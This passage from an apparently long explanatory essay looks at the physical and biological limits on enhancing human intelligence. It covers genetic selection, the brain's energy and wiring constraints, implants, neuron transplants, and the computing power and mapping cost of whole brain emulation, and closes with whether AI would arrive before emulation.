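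Both sums assume that the effects are additive, so that each variant adds the same amount whatever other variants the person has. This is a good approximation within the normal range. Visscher and colleagues say that human data and breeding experiments both suggest that most genetic variation is additive. There is also a little evidence from far outside the normal range. The basketball player Shawn Bradley is 2.29 metres tall, about seven SDs above the average man, and geneticists found that his polygenic score for height was more than four SDs above average, which is roughly what an additive score of that accuracy should give. But he is one man, his case is about height, not intelligence, and a genome for +7 SD in IQ might need a score much further out, 20 SDs above average.

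Breeding provides the best evidence that selection can go so far. In 1896, researchers at the University of Illinois began selecting maize for the oil in its kernels. After about 100 generations, oil content had risen from 5 per cent to about 20 per cent, a change of more than 20 SDs. Martin Zuidhof and colleagues raised chickens from a 1957 breed and a 2005 breed on the same food. At eight weeks, the older breed weighed 0.9 kilograms and the newer one 4.2 kilograms. If the SD in the older flock was about a tenth of its average weight, the difference between the breeds is more than 30 SDs, produced in under 50 years.

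The Illinois team tested the oil in each generation and bred from the plants that had the most, so a variant that no longer raised oil content gained no further advantage. Someone selecting a human genome in the laboratory would instead rely on a score calculated from ordinary people, and would repeat its errors in every round. Strong selection also favours variants whose effects researchers have overestimated. Karavani and colleagues add that animal breeders owe much of their recent success with genetic scores to shorter generations, because they can now judge a young bull by its DNA without waiting for its offspring.

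Breeders can also accept side effects that parents could not, such as the poor health of meat chickens and dairy cattle. Visscher and colleagues warn of a similar danger in people, because many variants affect several traits and natural selection often works against extremes. They think an embryo edited for a very large change might not survive.

Smaller steps would reduce these risks, because geneticists could check whether a score still works among living people up to four SDs above average before anyone used it to create a child at that level. At +7 SD, there is probably nobody to study.

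## How energy, wiring and skull size limit a living brain

A brain grown from a genome chosen for high intelligence would still be made of living tissue. It would need fuel, blood and cooling, its fibres would take up space, and its signals would take time to cross it. Surgeons who added electrodes or new tissue to an adult's brain would face many of the same limits.

### Where the 20 watts go

Neurons spend most of their energy pumping ions, which are electrically charged atoms. A neuron at rest keeps most sodium ions outside its membrane. When it fires, some rush in, and an electrical pulse called a spike travels along the cell's output fibre, the axon. The axon ends in thousands of synapses, where the cell releases a chemical transmitter that lets ions into other neurons. Pumps must then push all these ions out again.

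David Attwell and Simon Laughlin added up these costs for rodents in *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain* (2001). Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell (2012), in *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum*, repeated the sum with better measurements:

| What the signalling energy pays for | 2001 estimate | 2012 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Sending spikes | 47% | 21% |
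| Receiving signals at synapses | 34% | 50% |
| Keeping cells ready to fire | 13% | 20% |
| Recycling transmitter | 3% | 4% |

The estimated share of energy used for spikes fell by more than half because the first budget relied on measurements from the squid's giant nerve fibre, where a spike lets in four times as much sodium as necessary. In neurons of the mammalian cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, a spike lets in only 24 per cent more than necessary.

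Both budgets leave out housekeeping, such as making fats and rebuilding the cell's internal scaffolding. *Non-signalling energy use in the developing rat brain* (Engl, Jolivet and colleagues, 2016) reports that only about half of the brain's energy goes directly on processing information. *The restless brain* reports that performing a task often adds less than 5 per cent to the energy the brain uses at rest.

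The budget allows very few neurons to be busy at once. Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, started from the glucose that the human cortex burns and subtracted housekeeping and the cost of keeping cells ready to fire. That left 13 per cent for spikes, enough for each neuron to fire 0.16 times a second, or about once every six seconds. A neuron sending a strong signal might fire 50 times a second, so if the rest stayed silent, the cortex could afford strong signals from only one neuron in

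50 / 0.16 ≈ 312

Lennie used an older estimate of the energy a spike uses, which was too high. Correcting it raises the share of cortical neurons that can be substantially active at once only to about one in 230 (our calculation). The most generous assumptions in the paper give about one in 50.

If energy supply limited thought, a small increase would help a lot, because most of the energy the cortex uses doesn't depend on how often its neurons fire. By Lennie's figures, ten times as many spikes would only about double the cortex's consumption, adding roughly 9 watts, or 190 kilocalories a day. About 3 per cent of neurons could then be strongly active, which is close to the share Lennie gives as the most energy-efficient. But nobody knows whether a brain with more spikes would think better, and in an epileptic seizure, too many neurons firing together stop a person from thinking.

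Most of the energy a signal uses seems to go into delivering it. In *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, Levy and Calvert (2021) count sending spikes and releasing transmitter as communication, and only what a neuron does with the signals it receives as computation. The preprint, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, puts computation in the cortex at 0.1 watts and long-distance communication at 3.5 watts. The ratio depends heavily on how processes are classified. An earlier draft, *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (2020), estimated twice as much power for computation and put communication at only about 20 times that amount.

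Levy and Calvert also calculate that a neuron's computation uses about 10^8 times as much energy per bit as the Landauer limit, the physical minimum, so this limit is not what constrains brains.

### Food

A second brain's worth of power would cost very little to feed:

20 W × 86,400 seconds / 4,184 joules per kilocalorie ≈ 410 kilocalories a day

The human brain uses about 100 grams of sugar a day, which would have been a serious burden for an ape that had to find its food. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* (Herculano-Houzel, 2011) compared six species of rodents and primates, including humans, and found that each neuron uses roughly the same amount of glucose whatever the size of the brain. A brain's energy use therefore rises in proportion to its number of neurons.

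In 2012, Karina Fonseca-Azevedo and Suzana Herculano-Houzel estimated how many calories a primate of a given size can gather in an hour. They concluded that someone with a modern human's body and brain would need to feed for more than nine hours a day on a great ape's diet. They suggested that cooking, which makes food easier to chew and digest, removed this limit for human ancestors.

*Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking* disputes the calculation because its feeding rates came from ten species that live mostly on plants and fruit, whereas early humans also ate meat and fat. The dispute is about how human ancestors overcame the limit, which no longer applies to people with enough to eat.

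A brain that used more energy would strain children more than adults. According to *From fossils to mind*, a child's brain uses more than 60 per cent of the body's resting energy at the age when neurons are forming connections fastest. Doubling the brain's consumption would therefore raise the child's resting energy needs by more than 60 per cent, while the rest of the body also has to grow.

### Blood, heat and birth

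Neurons depend on blood to deliver glucose and oxygen. The brain has about 400 miles of blood vessels, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025). *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* (2014) reports that capillaries, the finest vessels, fill only 1 to 2 per cent of the cortex in adult mammals of every size. Doubling their number would therefore hardly enlarge the brain.

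The heart could also supply more blood. At rest it pumps five litres a minute, of which about 750 millilitres pass through the brain, and in hard exercise it can pump 20 litres or more. Getting an adult's brain to grow healthy new vessels where it needs them is harder, and fragile ones can bleed and cause a stroke. A brain that was larger from the start would grow its own vessels as it developed.

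Blood also carries away most of the heat. At 750 millilitres a minute, or 12.5 a second, and with each millilitre absorbing about 3.8 joules per degree, the blood warms by

20 / (12.5 × 3.8) ≈ 0.4 °C

on its way through the brain. If the power doubled and the blood flow doubled with it, the rise would still be 0.4 degrees. Heat would become a danger only if the brain used more power without getting more blood. The body as a whole could easily get rid of another 20 watts, since even a gentle walk produces more extra heat than that.

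Whales and elephants show that living tissue can meet these demands in a much larger brain. A sperm whale's brain weighs about 8 kilograms, roughly six times as much as a person's.

Birth is a tighter limit for humans. A newborn's head is about 9.5 centimetres across at its widest. If its volume doubled and its shape stayed the same, it would be about 12 centimetres across, too wide for most women to deliver safely. Caesarean sections avoid this limit and already account for about a fifth of births worldwide. Most of the brain's growth happens after birth, so a child could also be born with a head of ordinary size that then grew faster or for longer.

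Brain size may also depend on how much energy a mother can provide early in her child's life. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* finds good support for this idea among apes and humans. Better food could relax that limit too, but only as far as the mother's placenta and metabolism could pass the energy on.

### What doubling the cortex would do to its wiring

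The brain's grey matter contains the bodies of neurons and most of their synapses. Its white matter consists of long axons, most of them wrapped in myelin, a fatty insulation that speeds up their signals. Larger brains need proportionately more white matter because the axons connecting their neurons have to be longer.

In 2000, the neuroscientists Kechen Zhang and Terrence Sejnowski found that the volume of white matter rises as the volume of grey matter to the power 1.23. Werbos and Wack (2026), in *Beyond scaling*, describe this result, which covers 59 species of mammal, and report that white matter in the human brain is about 77 per cent of the volume of grey matter by midlife. If the same rule held for a human brain with twice the grey matter, the white matter would grow by a factor of

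2^1.23 ≈ 2.35

If the present grey matter is 1 unit and the white matter 0.77, the total would rise from 1.77 units to 2 + 0.77 × 2.35, or 3.81. The brain would be 2.15 times its present volume, and distances across it would be about 29 per cent longer. If white matter only doubled, distances would still grow by 26 per cent.

This penalty is modest, and it is a little smaller for primates alone. *Frontal White Matter Volume Is Associated with Brain Enlargement* puts the primate exponent at 1.18, which gives a factor of 2.27. Primates also pack neurons better than rodents do. *Different scaling of white matter volume, cortical connectivity, and gyrification* finds that a cortex with twice as many neurons takes up about twice the space in primates and about three times the space in rodents.

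Signals also take longer to travel longer distances. Werbos and Wack report that signals between the two halves of the human brain take from a few milliseconds along thick fibres to more than 15 along thin ones at the front. In the enlarged brain, a signal that now takes 15 milliseconds would take about 19.

Thicker axons would restore the speed, since a signal in a myelinated axon travels at a speed roughly proportional to the axon's diameter. But thicker axons make the brain larger, which lengthens the distances again. Suppose that the doubled cortex had twice as many long axons as now, and that every one had to deliver its signals as quickly as before. If the brain became *s* times as wide, each axon would have to be *s* times as long and *s* times as thick, so its volume would grow by *s*³. The grey matter would simply double. The total would then have to satisfy

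1.77*s*³ = 2 + 2 × 0.77*s*³

which gives *s*³ ≈ 8.7. A cortex with twice the grey matter and no extra delay would need a brain nearly nine times the present volume. The answer is sensitive to the starting point: if white matter were 60 per cent of grey matter instead of 77, the brain would need only five times the volume. But in either case it is much more than double.

Evolution has not enlarged brains in this way. *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity* compared 14 primate species and found that larger brains have fewer long-range links for their size, and that signals take longer paths through them. *How does connectivity between cortical areas depend on brain size* gives a reason to limit wiring, which is that above some size the fibres would take up more space than the tissue they connect. Under the 1.23 rule, the human brain would reach that point with about three times its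 present grey matter.

It is unclear how much the delays would harm thinking. Four extra milliseconds is short compared with the quarter of a second people take to react to a light. Werbos and Wack believe that intelligence depends on precisely timed cycles of signals and fails when the timing deteriorates, but their theory is speculative. A larger brain might avoid much of the delay by doing more work within each region and sending fewer messages between regions.

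In a 2012 paper, the Dutch neuroscientist Michel Hofman argued that a brain built on the human plan would reach its greatest processing capacity at about 3,500 cubic centimetres, two to three times the present size. Beyond that, longer delays and the space taken by wiring would outweigh the benefit of more neurons. Hofman's *Evolution of the human brain* describes the trends behind this reasoning: from smaller to larger primate brains, grey matter increases almost in proportion to total volume, while white matter increases faster.

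The estimate extends those trends far beyond any living primate, and it assumes that a larger brain would have the same kinds of cells and the same pattern of wiring. An engineer who could change either might do better. The estimate is also for processing capacity, which nobody knows how to convert into IQ.

### Brain size and test scores

People with larger brains score slightly higher on intelligence tests. In 2015, Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues combined 88 brain-scan studies and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ. Differences in brain size therefore account for about 6 per cent of the variation in scores.

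Comparing siblings removes many differences in wealth and upbringing that might affect both brain size and intelligence test scores. In 2019, James Lee and colleagues did this with brain scans of about 1,000 Americans and found a correlation of 0.18 between brain size and scores within families, after correcting for measurement error in the tests. This makes it more likely that a larger brain contributes something to intelligence, though other differences between siblings could still explain part of the correlation.

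The standard deviation of brain volume is roughly 10 per cent of the average, so a doubled brain would be about ten SDs above it. Extending the two correlations that far gives

10 × 0.24 × 15 = 36 IQ points

10 × 0.18 × 15 = 27 IQ points

Even the larger figure is only about a third of the way to +7 SD. By the same calculation, reaching +7 SD through size alone would take a brain of about 5,300 cubic centimetres, well above the size at which Hofman expects capacity to start falling.

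These estimates could be far too high or far too low. Almost everyone in the studies had a brain within 30 per cent of the average size, and nobody had one twice that size. Men's brains are about 10 per cent larger than women's on average, yet men and women have similar average IQs, so volume alone is a poor guide to intelligence even in the normal range. According to Werbos and Wack, pilot whales have about 37 billion neurons in their cortex, more than twice the 16 billion in humans, but they have produced nothing like human science.

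The comparison with chimpanzees suggests a larger effect. Human brains are about three times as large as theirs, and the difference in ability looks far greater than a few SDs. But evolution also changed the organisation of the human brain as it grew, and humans gained language and culture. Doubling the brain's size alone might add less than calculated, while also improving its organisation might add much more.

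### Implants

Implants could add connections to the brain without enlarging it, but today's devices provide far fewer than the million or more that Benson-Tilsen thinks necessary. Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads. At 16 electrodes per thread, a million connections would require 62,500 threads.

If each connection destroyed 100 neurons, a million connections would destroy 100 million, which is only about 0.6 per cent of the neurons in the cortex. The location of the damage and the possible complications are greater dangers. Each of the 62,500 insertions could tear a blood vessel or start an infection, and scar tissue can gradually cut electrodes off from the cells around them. Threads can also pull out of the brain, as most of them did within weeks in Neuralink's first patient in 2024, though engineers recovered much of the lost performance by changing the software.

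Companies developing brain implants are trying to restore lost abilities, not add new ones. Neuralink reported 12 people with implants in September 2025 and 21 trial participants in January 2026, most of whom use the device to control computers because they cannot move their hands. Synchron threads an implant with 16 electrodes into a blood vessel, which avoids opening the skull. Precision Neuroscience lays a thin film with 1,024 electrodes on the surface of the brain, and American regulators cleared it in 2025 for up to 30 days of use. That year they also allowed Paradromics to begin a trial of a 421-electrode implant intended to restore speech.

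In 2024, a team at the University of California, Davis, reported that a brain implant had helped a man with motor neurone disease whose speech had become almost impossible to understand. A computer used signals from the implant's 256 electrodes to turn his attempts to speak into text, with about 97 per cent accuracy from a vocabulary of 125,000 words. But the computer was recovering words he had already chosen, so we can learn little from the result about whether an implant could help people choose words better.

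More bandwidth might not help a healthy person much. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, published in late 2024, Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of the California Institute of Technology estimated that people act at only about 10 bits a second, although their senses take in around a billion. A fast typist presses about ten keys a second, and each letter of English carries about one bit because the letters before it make it fairly predictable. Zheng and Meister found similar rates in other tasks, from speaking to solving a Rubik's cube. They concluded that a person with a high-speed implant would still communicate at about 10 bits a second, so a telephone might work just as well.

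Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski replied in 2025 that the brain works at more than 10 bits a second. They argued that the estimate counts deliberate choices but neglects the constant stream of information needed to control the body, as when someone keeps their balance on rough ground. The criticism is fair if the figure is meant to measure everything the brain does. But a link to a computer would carry the deliberate choices that the estimate does count, so the criticism is no reason to think a faster link would let people express their thoughts much faster.

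Bits per second do not measure the quality of a decision, and quality matters more for intelligence enhancement. A beginner and the world champion each produce about 5 bits when they pick one of 30 legal chess moves. An implant that let the beginner move faster would not improve the moves, but one that improved the thinking behind them could be valuable even if the player's output stayed at a few bits a minute.

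### Wiring brains together

Benson-Tilsen therefore prefers to connect neurons to other neurons. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, he notes that white matter makes up about a tenth of a rodent's brain but half of a human's, and infers that fast long-distance communication is important for thinking. He guesses that wires or optical fibres would use about as much energy as axons but would be faster and take up less room. Light crosses 15 centimetres of glass fibre in under a billionth of a second, while a signal in an axon takes several thousandths of a second to travel that far.

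Most of that advantage would disappear unless the electrodes at each end could read and write signals just as quickly. Benson-Tilsen also points out that real synapses carry signals in both directions, and that the return signals may be important for learning. Electrodes would not supply those return signals, so an artificial link might transmit spikes perfectly without the neurons at either end learning to use them.

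The corpus callosum, the main bridge between the two halves of the brain, has about 200 million axons, 200 times as many as the million connections Benson-Tilsen has in mind. Surgeons have cut it in some people with severe epilepsy, and the patients' IQ scores usually changed little. They did lose the ability to combine some kinds of information. For example, they could not name an object shown only to the right half of the brain. The small change in IQ scores makes it hard to be confident that adding one million connections would have a large effect on them. However, these patients had grown up with the corpus callosum intact and had already learned what they needed from it.

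Links between people's brains are still very crude. In BrainNet, an experiment published in 2019 by researchers at the University of Washington and Carnegie Mellon, two people watched a game like Tetris and decided whether a falling block should turn. Sensors on their scalps detected the decision, and a magnetic pulse to a third person's brain conveyed it by producing either a flash of light or nothing. The third person, who could not see the whole game, made the right move 81 per cent of the time. Each sender transmitted only one bit at a time, far less information than the spoken words "turn it" carry.

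### Adding neurons

Room in the skull would not prevent a first attempt at transplanting neurons. Lennie gives a density of about 40,000 neurons per cubic millimetre of human cortex, so the 100 million that Benson-Tilsen proposes would occupy

100,000,000 / 40,000 = 2,500 cubic millimetres

or half a teaspoon. They would also add only about 0.6 per cent to the neurons in the cortex, so a large benefit would have to come from where they went and how they connected.

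Surgeons have already put lab-grown cells into human brains. Two small trials published in 2025, one run in Japan and the other in North America, tested these transplants for Parkinson's disease, which kills the neurons that make the chemical dopamine. The new cells survived and made dopamine without causing serious harm. Improving thought would be much harder, because reasoning depends on precise connections, whereas these cells can help by releasing dopamine in roughly the right place.

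Animal experiments have gone further. In 2022, Sergiu Pașca's team at Stanford reported transplanting clusters of human neurons into the brains of newborn rats. The clusters grew to cover about a third of one side of the brain, responded when something touched the rats' whiskers, and could influence the rats' behaviour. The team used newborns because their brains were still forming connections, which suggests adults would benefit less.

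Larger transplants would soon run out of room because an adult's skull cannot stretch. Adding a tenth more cortical neurons would take up about 40 cubic centimetres, not counting any new white matter. Benson-Tilsen's alternative is to grow the extra tissue in a vat and wire it to the brain, which would remove the limit on size. But nobody can yet grow tissue that is useful for thinking, and the connection would need the same electrodes that make large implants impractical today.

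## What running human minds on computers would require

The size of the skull and birth canal would not limit a mind running on a computer, and its designers could add processors and memory. Its limits would come from the hardware and from how well people understood the brain they were copying.

An emulation has to reproduce how a brain works inside as well as what it does. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) contrasts an emulation with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style, but if you asked it about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, it would probably make one up. An emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that it had none, because it would contain a copy of whatever stores the person's memories.

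### From a brain to a program

To map a brain, technicians preserve it chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron through the stack of images, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of all the neurons and the connections between them. The process destroys the brain, so nobody could physically survive it.

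Researchers then have to work out how each neuron and synapse behaves. The microscope shows a synapse's shape but little of its chemistry, so they must infer the rest from shape and recordings of living neurons. Finally, a computer runs the model, typically updating each neuron every tenth of a millisecond, while a simulated body supplies sensations and carries out movements.

A perfect emulation of an average person would be no cleverer than that person, but it could think faster on faster hardware. At a thousand times normal speed, it would do thirty years of thinking in 11 days. Engineers could also make a million copies of an emulated gifted researcher. They could enlarge an emulation without the delays that long, slow axons cause in a bigger living brain, though nobody knows how to connect extra neurons so that they improve thinking. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification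 methods* adds that experimenters could inspect everything inside an emulation and rerun the same thought with one component changed.

### How much computation and power

Estimates of the computing power needed differ enormously because nobody knows how much biological detail matters. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then both at Oxford, published a roadmap that estimated the computing power needed at each level of detail. The table converts some of their estimates into electrical power. It assumes a Blackwell Ultra, one of Nvidia's leading chips, which performs at most about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers and uses roughly 2 kilowatts, including its share of networking and cooling. That is slightly more than 10^12 operations per joule, which the table rounds down to 10^12.

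| What the model follows | Operations a second | One mind at normal speed | A thousand times faster | A million copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 10^15 | 1 kW | 1 MW | 1 GW |
| Each neuron's spikes | 10^18 | 1 MW | 1 GW | 1 TW |
| Electrical activity in each part of a neuron | 10^22 | 10 GW | 10 TW | 10,000 TW |
| Chemical reactions inside neurons | 10^25 | 10 TW | 10,000 TW | 10 million TW |
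| The positions of protein complexes | 10^30 | 1 million TW | 1 billion TW | 1 trillion TW |

If simulating neurons' spikes is enough to reproduce a mind, running one mind would use 50,000 times as much power as a brain. A million copies would use about 5 per cent of the energy the world uses now, whereas a million living brains use 20 megawatts. If the model had to follow electrical activity in each part of a neuron, running one mind at normal speed would take the output of about ten large nuclear reactors. For the kind of model in the table's last row, one mind would need about six times the power of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

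Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, reached much lower figures in 2020 because he estimated the computation needed to match the brain's abilities, with or without copying a particular person. Counting the operations needed to imitate each synapse and neuron gave 10^13 to 10^17 a second. Scaling up from the retina, whose function is fairly well understood, gave about 10^12 to 10^15. The brain's energy use and the Landauer limit gave a ceiling of about 7 × 10^21. He thought 10^15 was more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and put the chance of needing more than 10^21 below 10 per cent. An emulation could well need more than 10^15, because it must also preserve one person's memories and character.

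Memory may be a tighter limit than speed. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a model of a mouse brain needs 15 to 30 kilobytes for each neuron. If human neurons needed the same, a brain's 86 billion neurons would take up 1.3 to 2.6 million gigabytes. A Blackwell Ultra chip holds 288 gigabytes, so storing the model would take about 4,500 to 9,000 chips, although 400 could supply the 10^18 operations. Moving data between the chips is harder still. Zanichelli and colleagues report that every two years, processing power has tripled, while the speed of connections between chips has grown by a factor of only 1.4.

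The largest brain simulation so far falls far short of the figures in the table. Lu and colleagues simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,012 graphics chips, running 65 to 119 times slower than real time. If each chip drew 300 watts, simulating one second used at least 270 million joules, compared with 20 joules for a real brain. The model had 48 trillion synapses, while the human neocortex alone has about 164 trillion. Its wiring came from statistics based on brain scans, so it did not copy any particular person's brain. Running even this model at a thousand times real time would require making it at least 65,000 times faster.

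### Why the brain's efficiency does not settle the matter

In 2015 the physicist Lawrence Krauss estimated that a computer matching the human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, compared with about 10 watts for a brain. He estimated that engineers would take about 120 years to close that gap, and argued that thinking computers were therefore a long way off.

Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, replied that such a calculation can produce any answer, depending on how many operations one assumes the brain performs. Computers then in use used about 25 billionths of a joule per operation, so Krauss's 10 terawatts would have powered 4 × 10^20 operations a second, more than most estimates require. The 2026 chips in the table would need about 400 megawatts for the same number of operations. That is a 25,000-fold improvement in 11 years, though part of it comes from comparing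 the best new chips with the average old computer.

The number of operations also depends on which model of a neuron the simulation uses. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which follow the flow of ions through the cell's membrane, take about 1,200 operations to simulate a millisecond. A simpler model by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich takes 13 and may reproduce the behaviour that matters. Special-purpose chips could make the simulation another ten to a hundred times more efficient.

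Sandberg's best argument applies more to AI than to emulation. A computer can add a thousand numbers in microseconds, a job that might take a person an hour, because it works on the numbers directly instead of through billions of neural firings. An emulated person would still add the way a human does, and the computer would have to simulate every neural firing involved. A thinking system can run on 20 watts, as the brain does, but a new kind of AI might need far less power and an emulation far more.

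### What researchers have built

The worm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, and biologists published its wiring in 1986. Forty years later nobody has a complete emulation of it. The OpenWorm project, begun in 2011, can make a simulated worm crawl, and a newer model reproduces the zigzag path that worms take towards food. Progress has been slow partly because wiring does not fully determine how signals travel. Randi and colleagues stimulated neurons one at a time, measured the effects on other neurons across 23,433 pairs, and found that signals often took routes one would not predict from the wiring. Neurons also affect one another by releasing chemicals outside their synapses.

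The fruit fly is the best success so far. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the connectome of an adult female's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Software traced the cells, and people spent 33 person-years correcting its errors. Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model in which each neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold. They set the strength of each connection by its number of synapses and adjusted only one number, a scale factor for the whole brain, so that stimulating the fly's sugar sensors made a feeding neuron fire at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate. Of 164 predictions they checked against experiments, mostly about feeding and grooming, 91 per cent were right.

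That is impressive for a model with one adjustable number, and it suggests that researchers can learn a good deal from wiring alone about which neurons drive a simple action. But the simulated neurons are silent until stimulated, while a real fly's brain is always active. The model also leaves out most of the chemicals that change how neurons respond, and it does not learn. Shiu co-authored the 2025 report, which describes his model favourably, and he owns shares in the brain-emulation company Eon Systems.

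A mouse has about 70 million neurons, 500 times as many as a fly. The largest piece of mouse brain that anyone has mapped in full detail is a cubic millimetre, about 0.2 per cent of the whole, and current projects aim for ten cubic millimetres. According to Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer*, the Wellcome Trust estimated in 2023 that imaging the rest would cost $200 million to $300 million and occupy 20 electron microscopes for about five years, and that human proofreading would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion. Zanichelli and colleagues think finishing in five years would take 40 to 50 microscopes, but they report that better software has cut the cost of proofreading to about that of imaging, at least for small volumes. If that held for a whole brain, the map might cost around half a billion dollars.

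A human brain has almost 3,000 times the volume of a mouse's. At the same cost per cubic millimetre as for a mouse, mapping one would cost between $1 trillion and $2 trillion, and storing the images would take at least 2 billion terabytes. Costs will probably fall a long way before anyone tries. Mapping cost about $16,500 per neuron in the worm and around $100 per neuron in recent work on zebrafish larvae. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates that human emulation is a few decades away.

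### What nobody has shown

Nobody has trained an animal, scanned its brain and built a model that remembers what the animal learned. That experiment would test the central assumption of emulation, that a scan captures what makes one mind different from another. It could be done with an animal as simple as a fly, since flies form memories too.

It is also unclear whether researchers can work out from a neuron's structure how it behaves. In small, transparent animals they can check by watching the living neurons, though even in these nobody has recorded every spike from more than 90 per cent of a brain at once. In mice, scattered light hides everything more than about 1.5 millimetres deep, and the best recordings cover about a million neurons, or just over 1 per cent of the brain's neurons. Encouragingly, Holler and colleagues found that the size of a synapse in the mouse cortex reliably predicts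 its strength, but building an emulation would also require knowing how each synapse changes with use.

Benson-Tilsen says that researchers have some grasp of what happens in a neuron in less than a second, but know little about processes that take more than five seconds, which he thinks are essential to the kind of thinking that matters. Much in the 2025 report supports this view. Some signalling molecules act for hours, and researchers can track only a few of the hundreds in a mouse's brain. Lasting changes in synapses take hours or days and are very hard to observe in living tissue. Even the more detailed of the report's two scenarios for computing needs leaves these changes out, so the emulations it describes could not form new memories.

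An emulation with that defect might hold a normal conversation for a minute but lose track of it after ten. Even running faster or in many copies, it would be useless for the problems Benson-Tilsen wants solved, which take years of accumulated thought. Short tests could also miss the defect.

### How far physics would allow engineers to go

Today's chips are a long way from any physical limit. A Blackwell Ultra uses about 6 × 10^-13 joules for each operation, some 200 million times the Landauer limit for erasing one bit. Suppose that engineers reached that limit and that each operation erased 16 bits. A mind simulated at 10^22 operations a second would then need

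10^22 × 16 × 3 × 10^-21 ≈ 500 watts

instead of the 10 gigawatts in the table. Real circuits would need more, because at the limit itself random heat would keep flipping bits, but there is room for an enormous improvement.

The brain is also far from the limit, as Levy and Calvert's figures showed. Sandberg cites a study of simplified neurons that lost about one bit of information with each spike. If 100 billion neurons each fired once a second, erasing that much information would take at least 3 × 10^-10 watts, about 70 billion times less than a brain uses. He calls this a very weak lower bound, because real neurons may discard far more information.

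The physicist Seth Lloyd worked out in 2000 how powerful a computer could be if only the laws of physics limited it. Quantum mechanics sets the shortest time in which a system with a given energy *E* can change from one state to a clearly different one, so the most operations it can perform in a second is

2*E* / π*ħ*

where *ħ* is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10^-34 joule-seconds. If a computer could use all the energy in a kilogram of matter (*E* = *mc*², or 9 × 10^16 joules), it could perform 5 × 10^50 operations a second. At 10^18 each, that is enough for 5 × 10^32 human minds. Lloyd also calculated that a litre could hold about 10^31 bits. But the matter in such a computer would be at roughly 600 million degrees, hotter than the centre of the Sun, and nobody has any idea how to build one. His figures show that the laws of physics leave a great deal of room, but say nothing about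 how much of it engineers could use.

### Size against speed

A larger computer can hold a larger mind, but its parts have to wait longer to hear from one another. In a human brain, a signal takes about 10 milliseconds to get from one side to the other. If a mind on a computer is to think *s* times as fast as a person and to be equally well connected, light must be able to cross it in 10/*s* milliseconds. Its greatest possible width is therefore

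300,000 km per second × 0.01 seconds / *s* = 3,000 km / *s*

| Computer | Width | Time for light to cross | Greatest speed compared with a brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of a small room | 3 m | 10 billionths of a second | 1 million times faster |
| Data-centre campus | 3 km | 10 millionths of a second | 1,000 times faster |
| Size of Earth | 12,700 km | 0.042 seconds | 4 times slower |
| Shell around the Sun, as wide as Earth's orbit | 300 million km | 17 minutes | 100,000 times slower |
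| From the Sun to the nearest star | 4.2 light-years | 4.2 years | 13 billion times slower |

A planet-sized computer would have about 10^24 times the volume of a human brain, yet it would take only about four seconds to have a thought that takes a person one second. The same thought would take the shell around the Sun 28 hours. A mind that stretched to the nearest star would need about 420 years, so if it had started thinking at the Big Bang, it would by now have done about as much thinking as a person does in a year.

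These delays apply only to thoughts that involve the whole mind. Each part could still think quickly by itself, and a sensible design would keep closely connected parts near one another. But if parts near two stars exchanged messages only every few years and thought independently in between, they would be more like two separate minds than one.

Heat and communication delays would limit how fast a mind could run. A mind that needed 10^18 operations a second at normal speed would draw 1 terawatt on 2026 chips if it ran a million times faster, and a machine the size of a small room would have to shed all of that power as heat. A thousandfold speed-up is more realistic because it would need 1 gigawatt, about what the largest data centres draw, and those data centres would fit within 3 kilometres. Even then, signals that neighbouring neurons exchange within a millisecond would have to arrive within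 a millionth of a second, which is less time than large networks of chips usually take to deliver a message.

### Whether AI would come first

To emulate a brain, researchers would have to find out which features of neurons matter and how synapses change when people learn. Anyone with that knowledge could build a learning machine on the same principles without scanning anybody. The machine would have to work, but it would not need a person's memories, a realistic body or an emulation's fidelity to the original brain. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called such a machine neuromorphic AI and worried that a push for emulation would produce it before an emulation. Benson-Tilsen shares the worry, and adds that a skull would not limit the size of a partly successful emulation.

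Progress so far gives this argument only modest support. The worm's connectome has been available for 40 years, but no one has learned from it how to build a powerful AI, because a map of connections does not explain what they do. The most relevant case is a model of the fly's visual system by Lappalainen and colleagues, who took the wiring from connectomes and trained the connection strengths on film clips until the network could detect motion. Its neurons came to respond much as a fly's do. So wiring diagrams can guide the design of a learning machine, but engineers could already build systems that detect motion. The risk would be much greater if someone discovered how the human cortex learns, and emulation requires at least part of that discovery.

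A simpler reason to expect AI before emulation is that AI is much further ahead. Zanichelli and colleagues guess that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on emulation. Much of the recent progress in mapping brains came from AI that traces neurons, so a breakthrough in AI would probably speed up emulation more than a breakthrough in emulation would speed up AI.

A ban on AGI would give brain emulation time to catch up, but exempting emulation from the ban would be difficult. A cluster of chips large enough to run a human mind could also train an AI, and inspectors might struggle to tell a faithful emulation from a neuromorphic machine. Embryo selection does not raise this enforcement problem. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* describes uses that emulations might still have after superintelligence arrived, such as providing a reliable record of what humans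 value, but by then humans would no longer be improving themselves unaided.

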